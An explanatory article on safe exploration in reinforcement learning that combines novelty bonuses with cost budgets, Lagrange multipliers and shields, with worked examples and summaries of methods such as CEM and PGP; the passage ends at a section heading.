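# Combining exploration rewards with safety cost constraints and shields in reinforcement learning

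## Exploration rewards, cost budgets and action filters

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts learns to choose actions that earn more. To find those actions, it has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict, and some of those consequences are harmful. Safe exploration is the study of how to let the agent learn without doing unacceptable damage.

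*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) describes a simulated wheeled robot that has to reach a series of marked spots among small blocks representing fragile objects, such as vases. If its designer also rewards it for going where it has rarely been, the open middle of the room soon stops earning that reward. The floor behind the vases still earns it, because the vases are in the way and the robot has hardly ever been there. A toppled vase is also a new sight. The novelty reward therefore draws the robot towards the vases, while a limit on breakages holds it back.

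Exploration rewards can also draw agents toward danger in video games. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded an agent for novelty in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of trap-filled rooms where points are scarce. The novelty reward often spiked when the character lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. Once the agent had collected the points it could reliably get, it often kept putting itself in danger by jumping back and forth over a rolling skull or moving in between laser gates. Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that dangerous states stay novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent's past experience contains few of them. They based this explanation on watching the agent and ran no controlled test of it, but it fits the robot and its vases equally well.

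### States, policies and returns

A state $s$ describes the situation at one moment: where the robot is, how fast it is moving, where the vases stand. An action $a$ is what the agent does next, here a pair of motor commands. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and gives for each state either one action or a probability for each. An episode is one attempt, from a starting state until the task ends or the time $T$ runs out. The return is the total reward over an episode. Most algorithms multiply a reward that lies $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with the discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

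$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the expectation averages over chance in the policy and in the world. The states, actions, rewards and discount factor, together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, make up a Markov decision process (MDP).

The reward $r$ that the designer defines for doing the task is the extrinsic reward. The pay for novelty is an intrinsic reward, or exploration bonus, which the agent's own software computes from what the agent has already seen. The usual way to combine them is to add them up:

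$$r(s,a) + \beta\, b(s,a).$$

Here $b$ is the bonus and $\beta$ is a weight the designer chooses. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) lowers $\beta$ as training goes on.

An exploration bonus matters most when the task reward is rare. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues' agent reached a mean score of 8,152 by the end of training with the bonus, compared with 2,497 for a standard learning algorithm without it. On Solaris, another Atari game, the scores were similar, at 3,282 with the bonus and 3,387 without it.

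### Four kinds of bonus, and how they fade

The simplest bonus counts visits. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, start from a bonus proportional to $N(s,a)^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$. The square root comes from statistics: the margin of error of an estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, however, so raw counts would tell it nothing. Bellemare and colleagues get round this with a pseudo-count. A model gives an image the probability $\rho$ before the agent sees it and $\rho'$ after one more sighting, and the pseudo-count is the number of earlier sightings that would explain the change:

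$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

A rise from 0.0100 to 0.0198 gives a pseudo-count of about 1. A rise from 0.0100 to only 0.0101 gives about 99, because the model had already been trained on many similar images.

A prediction-error bonus rewards the agent for observations that a learned model gets wrong. In Burda and colleagues' random network distillation (RND), a neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers from the agent's past observations, and the bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs.

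Disagreement between learned models is another signal. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five models to predict the next state and use the variance of their predictions as a reward for the agent. The models agree where they have all had plenty of data, so the reward there is low. Pathak and colleagues also ran the method on a real robot arm, which learned to interact with objects from scratch.

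State entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its visits over states. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises $H(d_\pi) = -\sum_s d_\pi(s)\log d_\pi(s)$, where $d_\pi(s)$ is the discounted share of time that $\pi$ spends in state $s$. Their algorithm repeatedly plans for a reward that is higher in states its earlier policies visit less. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk and Kamoski (2026) pursue the same even coverage over the long run. Without a separate limit on damage, this objective counts time in states with broken vases the same as time in any other state.

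Early in training almost everything is new, so the bonuses are high almost everywhere. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives the count bonus as $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ after $N$ earlier sightings. The bonus is therefore 1 on the first visit to a place, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. The total grows roughly as twice the square root of the number of visits, so the first quarter of the visits yield about half of it. Caron and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, bonuses based on information gain (the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how the world works) also go to zero as data accumulate. They also show that the expected information gain from an action equals a measure of disagreement among the agent's models, which connects their theorem to the kind of bonus Pathak and colleagues use.

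More data reduces the prediction error that comes from epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to lack of data, but not the error that comes from randomness. No model can predict the next frame of a television showing static, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting what comes next may watch static forever. Burda and colleagues saw a version of this when they tried such a bonus. Their game repeated some of the agent's actions at random, and the agent kept moving back and forth across the boundary between two rooms, where it could never predict which side it would land on. RND avoids this problem because its prediction target is a fixed function of the observation. Disagreement avoids it because all the models converge on the same average prediction.

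An entropy reward stays above zero, but once the agent has visited all states equally often, the reward is the same in every state and doesn't draw the agent to one over another. A count-based bonus falls separately for each state as the agent visits it, so a robot that first gets through a door in the last week of training still receives the full bonus on the other side.

The exploration bonus is strongest when the agent has the least data about what breaks, which is awkward for safety. Letting the intrinsic return continue past "game over" can add to the danger, although it helped Burda and colleagues' agents find more rooms. An agent whose return stops at death has a reason to be careful, because dying forfeits all later novelty. When the return continues, the agent loses only the time it needs to get back to the same point. That is harmless in a simulator, but a physical robot can break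 things that a restart does not repair.

### A budget for cost

Most work on the subject states the limit on damage as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It adds to the MDP a cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$, separate from the reward, and a cost budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d.$$

Some versions also discount the costs. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, the cost is 1 at every step where the robot does something unsafe, such as touching a vase that the designer has included in the constraint, and 0 otherwise. The budget is then the average number of unsafe steps a policy may take per episode.

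A budget on average cost doesn't distinguish frequent small costs from rare large ones. With a budget of 1, a policy that hits one vase in every episode is acceptable, and so is one that hits none in nineteen episodes and twenty in the twentieth. A designer who cares about the difference can cap the probability of a high total, the average over the worst cases, or the expected cost in each state. Ray and colleagues list all of these variants but use the expected total in their own benchmark.

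Subtracting the cost from the reward at a fixed rate would be simpler, but the right rate is hard to choose. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the release note for the same benchmark, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, similarly notes that an agent will accept a collision penalty of 100 if it expects more reward elsewhere. If the fine is very high, however, the agent may fail to learn anything. Ray and colleagues point out that there is no formula a designer could check beforehand that converts a safety requirement into the right fine. In a CMDP, the designer specifies the acceptable outcome and the algorithm sets the penalty. It can do this, for instance, by raising and lowering a weight on cost, the Lagrange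 multiplier, during training.

An exploration bonus makes a fixed penalty even harder to choose. Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 5 for hitting a vase, and the unseen floor behind it earns a novelty bonus of 8 divided by the square root of the number of passes. The bonus is 8 on the first pass and about 5.7 on the second, so the robot goes through both times. On the third pass the bonus falls to about 4.6, and the penalty is finally large enough to stop the robot. The same penalty fails at the start of training and works for the rest of it. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer and Romoff, 2023) treats this drift as a difficulty for learning in general, because the agent is chasing a reward that changes as it learns.

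Designers who keep cost separate from reward must still decide what counts as a cost. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) credits the separation with preventing reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by harmful means, but it can only prevent harms that the cost function includes. In one of Ray and colleagues' environments, for example, the robot can hit a vase without incurring a cost. Ray and colleagues also address the criticism that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They reply that designers or algorithms can learn prohibitions from human data just as they learn rewards, and that a rule against striking people transfers between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular widget. They label part of this reply a conjecture.

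### Changing the objective or changing the action

A cost budget is part of the training objective, so it affects which policy the agent learns. After successful training, the robot steers around the vases without outside help.

A separate component can also enforce safety by checking each action the policy proposes before it reaches the motors. A shield allows only actions that are safe enough according to a model of the environment. A safety filter replaces a proposed continuous action, such as a pair of wheel speeds, with the nearest one that meets a safety condition. If the policy proposes full speed on both wheels towards a vase, the filter might slow one wheel so that the robot curves past. OpenAI mentions a cruder device for a factory arm, a switch that stops the arm whenever a person comes too close.

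An agent under a cost budget has to estimate the safety cost of its policies, and unless it starts with some knowledge of the hazards, it gets its data by incurring that cost. A shield or filter can protect vases in a robot's path from the first step, but only if it has a model of what is dangerous, either supplied by somebody or learned earlier by the agent. It also doesn't remove the exploration bonus for reaching the floor behind the vases. A policy that learned from reward alone may keep proposing to drive through them, and will do so if the filter fails or an engineer switches it off. Ray and colleagues warn that when a method moves an action to the closest one predicted to be safe, the result can depend on how the designer has scaled and encoded the actions, since that determines which actions count as close. A designer can also use a budget and a filter together.

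### Safe at the end or safe throughout

Suppose training runs for $n$ episodes and the agent follows policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$. Safety at the end of training requires only $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$, while safety throughout training requires $J_c(\pi_k) \le d$ for every $k$ from 1 to $n$. In a simulator, only the final policy matters, because no real vases break during training. A robot that learns in the actual room needs the stricter condition. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) applies $d$ to data collection as well as to tests. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* also requires safety in all $n$ episodes, but allows the robot to do its task badly during training.

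Ray and colleagues measure safety during training by the cost rate, which is the total cost of the whole run divided by its number of steps. Multiplying it by the average episode length gives the average cost per episode, which can be compared with $d$. They concede that, because the cost rate is an average, a long run can hide high costs early in training. Suppose the budget is two broken vases per episode, and the robot breaks twenty in each of its first 50 episodes, when the bonus is strongest, and one in each of the next 950. The final policy is within the budget, and so is the run's average of 1.95, even though the robot broke ten times as many vases as the budget allowed in each of the first 50 episodes.

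## Exploration in the objective, safety in the constraint

A designer who wants both an exploration bonus and a safety limit can add the bonus to the reward of a CMDP and leave the cost budget as it is:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\, b(s_t,a_t)\big)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d.$$

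The exploration bonus affects which permitted policy is best without changing which policies the cost budget permits. If the budget is an average of two broken vases per episode, a policy that breaks an average of three violates it, however much new floor the robot discovers. But an agent that doesn't know the costs in advance has to learn which policies are permitted, and the bonus influences where it explores to find out.

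If the designer lowers $\beta$ to zero during training, the problem becomes an ordinary CMDP with only the task reward. Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent bonus can pull the trained policy away from the best one for the task. *CIM* (2022) identifies the same problem with state entropy, because the reward for it does not fall to zero. Its agent instead maximises state entropy subject to a minimum task return. The minimum starts at zero, which an untrained agent already meets, and rises as the agent gets better at the task. This constraint protects task performance, so a designer who also wants to protect vases needs a second constraint for cost.

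Many safe reinforcement learning algorithms explore by rewarding randomness in the agent's choices. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) adds $\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))$ to the reward at every step, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the policy entropy, and maximises the total under a cost limit. The entropy is highest when the agent picks all its actions with equal probability. It is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure how much of the world the agent sees. For example, a robot that sends random commands to its wheels mostly jitters around its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection and adds a reward for the expected distance between the current state and the next one, with a cost limit but no task reward. This doesn't measure how much the agent sees either, because a robot driving in fast circles would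 also collect the reward.

Randomness can also make the constraint harder to satisfy, since an agent that acts at random next to a vase will sometimes hit it. In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) argue that policy entropy is a poor choice for teams of agents under strict safety limits. They reward the agents for rare observations instead. In six simulated domains, including groups of rovers and walking robots with several controllers, their agents matched or beat the usual baselines on the task and reduced unsafe behaviour by up to 50%.

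### A shortcut, a detour and a budget of 1

Suppose a robot can reach the far side of a room in two ways. A shortcut between the vases earns an exploration bonus of 10 and incurs a cost of 5. A detour along the wall earns 4 and costs nothing. The budget is an expected cost of 1 per episode, and there is no task reward. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability $p$, its expected bonus is

$$10p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 6p,$$

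and its expected cost is $5p$. The bonus rises with $p$, so the robot should take the shortcut as often as the budget allows. That means $5p = 1$, or one time in five, with an expected bonus of 5.2. No policy that always makes the same choice does as well within the budget: always taking the shortcut breaks it, and always taking the detour earns only 4.

Most algorithms look for this policy by charging the agent for cost. They give each unit of cost a price $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, and work with

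$$L(p,\lambda) = 4 + 6p - \lambda(5p - 1).$$

The agent chooses $p$ to make $L$ large, and the algorithm chooses $\lambda$ to make it small. After subtracting $\lambda$ times the safety cost, the bonus is $10 - 5\lambda$ for the shortcut and 4 for the detour, so the two routes are equal at $\lambda = 1.2$. This multiplier is also the rate at which the expected bonus grows with the budget. Raising the budget from 1 to 2 lets the agent take the shortcut two times in five and increases the expected bonus by 1.2, from 5.2 to 6.4.

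The example also shows why a fixed penalty is a poor substitute for a budget. With a penalty of 1.1 per unit of cost, the shortcut is worth 4.5, so the agent always takes it and incurs five times the permitted cost. With a penalty of 1.3, the shortcut is worth 3.5 and the agent never takes it. At exactly 1.2, the two routes are worth the same, so taking the shortcut one time in five earns the same penalised reward as any other mixture. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot-control models inside a learned simulation, rejects a fixed weight on cost for a similar reason.

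As the shortcut becomes familiar, its bonus falls. If the detour still gives a reward of 4, the balancing multiplier is 0.6 when the bonus is 7 and 0.2 when it is 5. In both cases, the best policy takes the shortcut one time in five. Once the bonus is below 4, the detour is better even without a penalty for cost, so the multiplier is zero and the robot does not use its cost budget. If an algorithm kept the multiplier at 1.2 after the bonus had fallen to 7, it would value the shortcut at 1 and give up exploration that the budget allows. If it set the multiplier at 0.6 from the start, it would initially value the shortcut at 7 and send the robot through the vases every time. Algorithms therefore adjust the multiplier during training.

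The detour also becomes familiar, and sooner than the shortcut, because the budget limits trips through the vases and the robot therefore takes the detour four times as often. Suppose both bonuses shrink as $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ after $N$ trips. After 20 shortcuts and 80 detours, the shortcut still earns about 2.2 and the detour about 0.4. The balancing multiplier has fallen to about 0.35, but the best policy still uses the whole budget on the shortcut.

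Under the best policy, four in five episodes cost nothing and one in five costs 5, for an average of 1. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a constraint on average cost soft. Setting the budget to zero makes it hard, because non-negative costs can average zero only if almost every episode costs nothing. In the example, a zero budget leaves only the detour, and the robot gives up 1.2 of expected bonus.

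*Saute RL* (2022) allows a hard limit above zero by adding the remaining safety budget to the state and requiring it to stay non-negative at every step. A robot with 1 left in its budget can then learn to avoid a shortcut with a cost of 5. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also adds the accumulated cost to the state, and argues that an average over all episodes gives the agent little information about which decision broke the limit. The size of the penalty and the threshold for applying it may need tuning for each new environment.

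### Why state entropy needs a pseudo-reward

Sometimes there is no task yet. A designer may want a robot to survey a building before anyone has decided what it should do there. The problem is then one of pure exploration under a cost budget:

$$\max_\pi \; H(d_\pi) = -\sum_s d_\pi(s)\log d_\pi(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d,$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is again the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. The constraint is still a sum of costs over steps, but the objective is no longer a sum of rewards over steps.

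If a robot spends each episode in either room A or room B, always choosing the same room gives an entropy of 0, while tossing a coin before each episode gives $\log 2$, about 0.69. Under any fixed reward for being in a room, the coin-tossing policy's expected reward is the average of what always choosing A and always choosing B earn. No fixed reward can therefore make it the only best policy, although it is the only one that maximises entropy.

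This matters because most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on value functions, which estimate the total reward still to come from a given state. They compute these estimates with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The equation requires a reward that depends only on what happens at that step. But room A's contribution to the entropy depends on how often the policy goes there across all episodes, so it changes whenever the policy does.

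Calculus offers a way round this. If the share of time in state $s$ changes by a tiny amount, the entropy changes at the rate

$$g(s) = \frac{\partial H}{\partial d_\pi(s)} = -\log d_\pi(s) - 1.$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of the entropy with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta H = \sum_s g(s)\,\nabla_\theta d_{\pi_\theta}(s).$$

With $g$ held fixed, the right-hand side is the gradient of the return for an ordinary reward $g(s)$, up to a constant factor, so standard policy-gradient methods can estimate it from sampled episodes. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, call $g$ a pseudo-reward. The algorithm computes $g$ from the current policy, updates the policy by one small step, and then computes $g$ again.

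Suppose the robot spends 90% of its time in A and 10% in B. The pseudo-rewards are about −0.89 for A and 1.30 for B, so the update increases the time spent in B. At an even split, both are about −0.31 and the updates no longer change the split. Each update must be small because the pseudo-reward is accurate only near the current policy. If the robot fully maximised the initial pseudo-reward, it would spend all its time in B, and its entropy would fall from 0.33 to 0.

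Hazan and colleagues' earlier algorithm does plan fully for a reward of this kind, and it covers states evenly by mixing the policies from many rounds. *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* (2020) argues that such a mixture is unsuitable for tasks that don't divide into episodes. Its method, MEPOL, trains a single policy by following the gradient of a state entropy estimate, and it has no safety constraint.

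### Constrained Entropy Maximization

Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, add a cost budget to this approach. Their Constrained Entropy Maximization algorithm maximises the entropy of the states visited over $T$ steps while keeping the expected undiscounted cost within the budget $d$. They leave the cost undiscounted because many real limits apply equally to early and late costs. For example, an electric vehicle uses as much charge in the last kilometre as in the first.

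In a continuous space, such as a set of positions and speeds, the agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so it cannot tally the share of time it spends in each one. CEM instead measures how far apart the visited states lie. For each of $N$ sampled states, it finds the distance $R_i$ to the $k$-th nearest other sample. States in a crowded region have close neighbours, and states in a sparsely visited region have distant ones. Leaving aside the corrections for sampling, the entropy estimate is

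$$\hat H = \text{constant} + \frac{m}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log R_i,$$

where $m$ is the number of dimensions of the state. To estimate the entropy of a slightly altered policy without running it, CEM reweights the samples from the current policy. Yang and Spaan choose $k$ by hand.

The reweighted estimate is reliable only if the new policy visits similar states to the old one. CEM therefore imposes a trust region. It stops updating the policy on a batch of data once the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new state distributions, a measure of how much they differ, reaches a threshold.

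Safety enters through the multiplier $\lambda$, which Yang and Spaan call the safety weight. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm compares the average undiscounted cost $\hat C$ with the budget:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\hat C - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Undiscounted costs are easy to use here, because the algorithm only has to add up what the sampled episodes cost. They are harder to use when working out which actions to change. Over a long episode, the total cost depends on hundreds of later decisions and chance events, so the estimated effect of any one action is very noisy. For the policy gradient, CEM therefore discounts the costs, which ties each action mainly to the costs that follow soon after it.

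Mixing discounted and undiscounted costs could in principle lead to the wrong policy. Yang and Spaan prove that if the policy update replaces the excess cost with any strictly increasing function of it, the same policy remains a solution and only the multiplier needs rescaling. When the episode length $T$ is much greater than $1/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted excess is approximately the undiscounted excess divided by $T(1-\gamma)$, which is a strictly increasing function of the undiscounted excess. For instance, with $T = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, an undiscounted budget of 25 corresponds to a discounted one of 2.5.

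Yang and Spaan tested CEM on five simulated tasks, with ten runs each and a cost of 1 for every unsafe interaction:

| Task | Dimensions of the state | What incurs a cost |
|---|---|---|
| BasicNav | 2 | Entering a hazard in the middle of a flat area |
| MountainCar | 2 | Driving too far to the left |
| CartPole | 4 | Moving the cart out of a permitted region |
| PointGoal | 36 | Touching a vase or entering one of several hazards |
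| CarButton | 56 | Pressing the wrong button, or meeting fixed hazards or moving obstacles |

Yang and Spaan compared CEM with MEPOL and with two versions of SAC-λ, a standard algorithm with a cost multiplier. One version maximised policy entropy alone. The other also received a bonus of $\log(R+1)$, where $R$ is the distance from the current state to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. MEPOL explored widely in all five tasks but exceeded the cost limit. Both SAC-λ versions ended up with safe policies, but they increased state entropy substantially only in MountainCar and CartPole, not in BasicNav, PointGoal or CarButton. Only CEM ended training with both wide coverage and a cost within the limit. The results are reported mainly as training curves, so it is easier to see that CEM did better than to judge by how much.

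The bonus version of SAC-λ is the baseline closest to the formulation at the start of this section, which combines a per-step bonus with a cost budget. It generally covered more states than the version without the bonus, but maps of visited states in the three simpler tasks show that it still missed much of the safe area, especially in BasicNav and CartPole. Yang and Spaan describe both SAC-λ versions as too conservative. The experiment does not establish whether the bonus caused the limited coverage, because CEM and SAC-λ also differ in how they learn.

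CEM raises its multiplier only after a batch of episodes has exceeded the budget. That is acceptable in a simulator, where Yang and Spaan intend the agent to learn before it guides another agent on a real task.

### The Policy Gradient Penalty method

Wolf and colleagues class CEM as a heuristic with no guarantee of finding the global optimum. Yang and Spaan do give a convergence result, but it concerns the multiplier and assumes that each policy update comes within a fixed error of the best one for the current multiplier. Wolf and colleagues' own algorithm, the Policy Gradient Penalty method (PGP), has no multiplier to tune. It maximises the entropy of state–action pairs and subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the excess cost:

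$$\max_\theta \; H(d_{\pi_\theta}) - \kappa\,\big[J_c(\pi_\theta) - d\,\big]_+^2 .$$

Here $J_c$ is the expected discounted cost, $\kappa$ is a weight the designer sets, and $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

In the shortcut example, this penalty turns the objective into $4 + 6p - \kappa(5p-1)^2$ whenever the expected cost exceeds 1. The maximum is at an expected cost of $1 + 0.6/\kappa$, as long as $\kappa$ is at least 0.15. The robot's expected cost is therefore 1.6 with $\kappa = 1$ and 1.06 with $\kappa = 10$. At the maximum, the marginal penalty per unit of cost is $2\kappa$ times the excess, or 1.2, which equals the balancing multiplier. If the shortcut's bonus falls to 7, the marginal penalty automatically drops to 0.6 and the excess halves. A quadratic penalty therefore adjusts to a fading bonus, unlike a fixed penalty per unit of cost, but it leaves a small excess,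 which is largest when the bonus is highest.

In each round, PGP samples one batch of episodes and estimates how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. It uses these estimates to compute pseudo-rewards for both the entropy and the penalty, then takes one gradient step. Using the same batch for all of these steps biases the gradient, and much of Wolf and colleagues' analysis bounds that bias.

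Their main theorem concerns the last iterate, the policy that training actually ends with. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, after enough rounds, its expected entropy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable and its expected excess cost is at most $\varepsilon$. The closest earlier method, by Ying and colleagues, guarantees only that the average over all $N$ rounds is nearly within the budget:

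$$\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big)\right]_+ \le \varepsilon .$$

An average of this kind lets rounds under the budget cancel out rounds over it. If the multiplier in the shortcut example swings back and forth across 1.2, training may produce a policy that always takes the detour in four rounds out of five and one that always takes the shortcut in the fifth, for an average cost of 1. But if training stops on a shortcut round, the engineer installs a robot that incurs a cost of 5 in every episode. Averaging the policies' neural network weights would not fix this, because the resulting network does not in general reproduce their average behaviour. A last-iterate guarantee rules out ending training on the shortcut policy, but it does not cover the policies that ran earlier in training.

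The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions and assumes, among other things, that small changes in visiting behaviour correspond to small changes in the policy's parameters. It requires a number of episodes that grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-6}$, so halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ multiplies that number by about 64. Wolf and colleagues expect this requirement to be pessimistic, and batches of eight episodes were enough in their grid-world experiments.

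The grid world is a version of FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses a frozen surface with four holes in the middle. The safety cost is 50 for a hole and −0.001 for every other tile, and the total must not exceed zero, which allows roughly one step in 50,000 to be in a hole. Wolf and colleagues compared PGP with Ying and colleagues' method, after tuning the latter, and checked the policies from the last 1,000 rounds of ten runs. PGP's policies were within 0.1 of the limit 97.2% of the time, against 65.3% for the earlier method, and within 0.01 of it 92.4% of the time, against 51.0%. In this grid, a value of 0.1 corresponds to about one step in 500 in a hole, so the looser tolerance is about a hundred times more permissive than the constraint.

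Too large a penalty weight mostly slowed training. On the grid, training settled after about 2,200 rounds with a weight of 0.005, the smallest in that comparison, and after about 10,000 with a weight of 100, while the final entropy barely changed. The weight needed also depends on the units of cost. When Wolf and colleagues lowered the cost of a hole from 50 to 2, they needed a larger weight to get similar results.

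A second experiment tested continuous states and actions, which the theorem does not cover. A cart on a rail had to explore by swinging a hanging pole upright without moving more than 2 units from the centre. Over the last 500 rounds of five runs, PGP kept the pole up for more than 60 steps in 86.1% of checks, compared with 41.6% for the earlier method. It was within 0.01 of the cost limit in 94.5% of checks, compared with 53.3%. As training went on, the agent learned to bring the cart right up to the 2-unit limit, because that let it swing the pole up sooner and visit more states. An engineer using such a method on a real cart should therefore set the limit some distance from the end of the rail.

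PGP can also use a constraint that isn't a cost. In a third experiment, Wolf and colleagues limited how far the explorer's visits could differ from those of a reference policy that always headed for the centre of an arena. As they relaxed the limit, the explorer covered the arena more evenly. Such a constraint is useful when a designer trusts an existing policy but cannot list everything that could go wrong, although it protects only as well as the reference policy does.

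### A fixed penalty for hard impacts

Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose not to use a budget. They wanted a robot hand to handle objects without hitting them hard, and pointed out that a cap on total force requires the designer to know in advance how much force the task needs. They also held that the rewards themselves should express how much roughness a task justifies. Their agent simply maximises a sum of three terms:

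$$r'_t = r_t + r^{f}_t + r^{s}_t,$$

the task reward, a penalty for impact and a bonus for surprise.

The impact $m$ at a fingertip is the increase in force from one time step to the next, so pressing hard is acceptable if the force builds gradually. The penalty is $-(1-a(m))\,m$, where $a(m) = 1/(1+e^{2(m-2)})$ expresses how acceptable the impact is. A jump of 1 newton lowers the reward by about 0.12, a jump of 2 newtons by 1, and a jump of 5 newtons by almost 5.

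When trained with only the task reward and the penalty, the hand learned not to touch anything. It was penalized for contact long before it first earned the task reward, and it could reliably stop losing points by avoiding contact. The surprise bonus is meant to draw it back to the object.

Huang and colleagues tested two bonuses for surprise. The first rewards the agent when five neural networks fail to predict the next state. The second applies only after an impact and rewards the agent when five networks fail to predict the impact penalty. They scale this second bonus so that it largely replaces the penalty after a light impact and nearly vanishes after a hard one. Without the scaling, an agent could get a large bonus for a hard impact because it had never tried one.

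In simulation with no task reward, rewarding surprise about the next state without the penalty produced maximum impacts of 5 to 15 newtons per attempt. With the penalty added, the range was 0 to 5 newtons for either kind of surprise. These figures exclude attempts in which the hand touched nothing. Surprise about the next state led the hand to try unusual finger positions with little contact, whereas surprise about the penalty led to frequent light touches.

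When the hand had to press a block with more than 5 newtons and impacts were penalized, only the agents that were curious about the penalty learned the task, and they learned it as fast as agents trained without the penalty. Huang and colleagues then made the block fragile, so that an impact above 3 newtons ended the attempt with a reward of −0.5, while success earned 5. Agents with only the task reward now failed as well, because they broke the block a few times and then avoided it. Agents that were curious about the penalty again learned fastest. This curiosity also worked better than the alternatives on a real Shadow Dexterous Hand, with three runs of 25,000 training steps.

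The fixed penalty works here partly because the agent can complete the task by pressing gradually, which incurs little penalty, so it does not face the all-or-nothing choice of the shortcut example. Huang and colleagues also held back the surprise bonus until the prediction networks had trained for 20,000 steps in simulation and 8,000 on the real hand. The agent therefore received no bonus at the start, when almost any contact would have been surprising.

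Huang and colleagues' design still has no setting for the maximum acceptable damage. Making the agent more tolerant of the penalty speeds up learning but makes its impacts harder on average, and the designer can find out how hard only by running it. They did not compare their agents with one trained under a cost budget. In the fragile-block task, the agent learned partly by breaking blocks, and nothing in the sum of rewards limited how many it could break.

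## Tuning the weight on safety costs during training

In the shortcut example, the two routes score equally when the weight on safety costs is 1.2. A training algorithm has to find this weight from the costs the agent incurs, then keep adjusting it as the exploration bonus changes.

Let $J$ be the expected total of task reward and bonus. Written for any policy, the Lagrangian from that example is

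$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

For a policy within the budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so $L$ is smallest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals $J$. For a policy over the budget, $L$ falls without limit as $\lambda$ grows. The policy with the highest minimum is therefore the best one within the budget, which is the solution to the original problem.

Jumping straight to the minimising $\lambda$ would make training erratic. As *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, if $\lambda$ has an upper limit, the minimiser switches from zero to that limit as soon as the cost crosses the budget. Algorithms usually take small steps instead. The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_c - d)$, so a step downhill gives CEM's update rule:

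$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(\hat C - d)\big),$$

with $\hat C$ again the measured cost per episode and $\eta$ the step size. The multiplier therefore rises only after an overspend. If it starts at zero, the training objective contains no penalty at all while the agent's cost climbs towards the limit.

### Three overspends before the first detour

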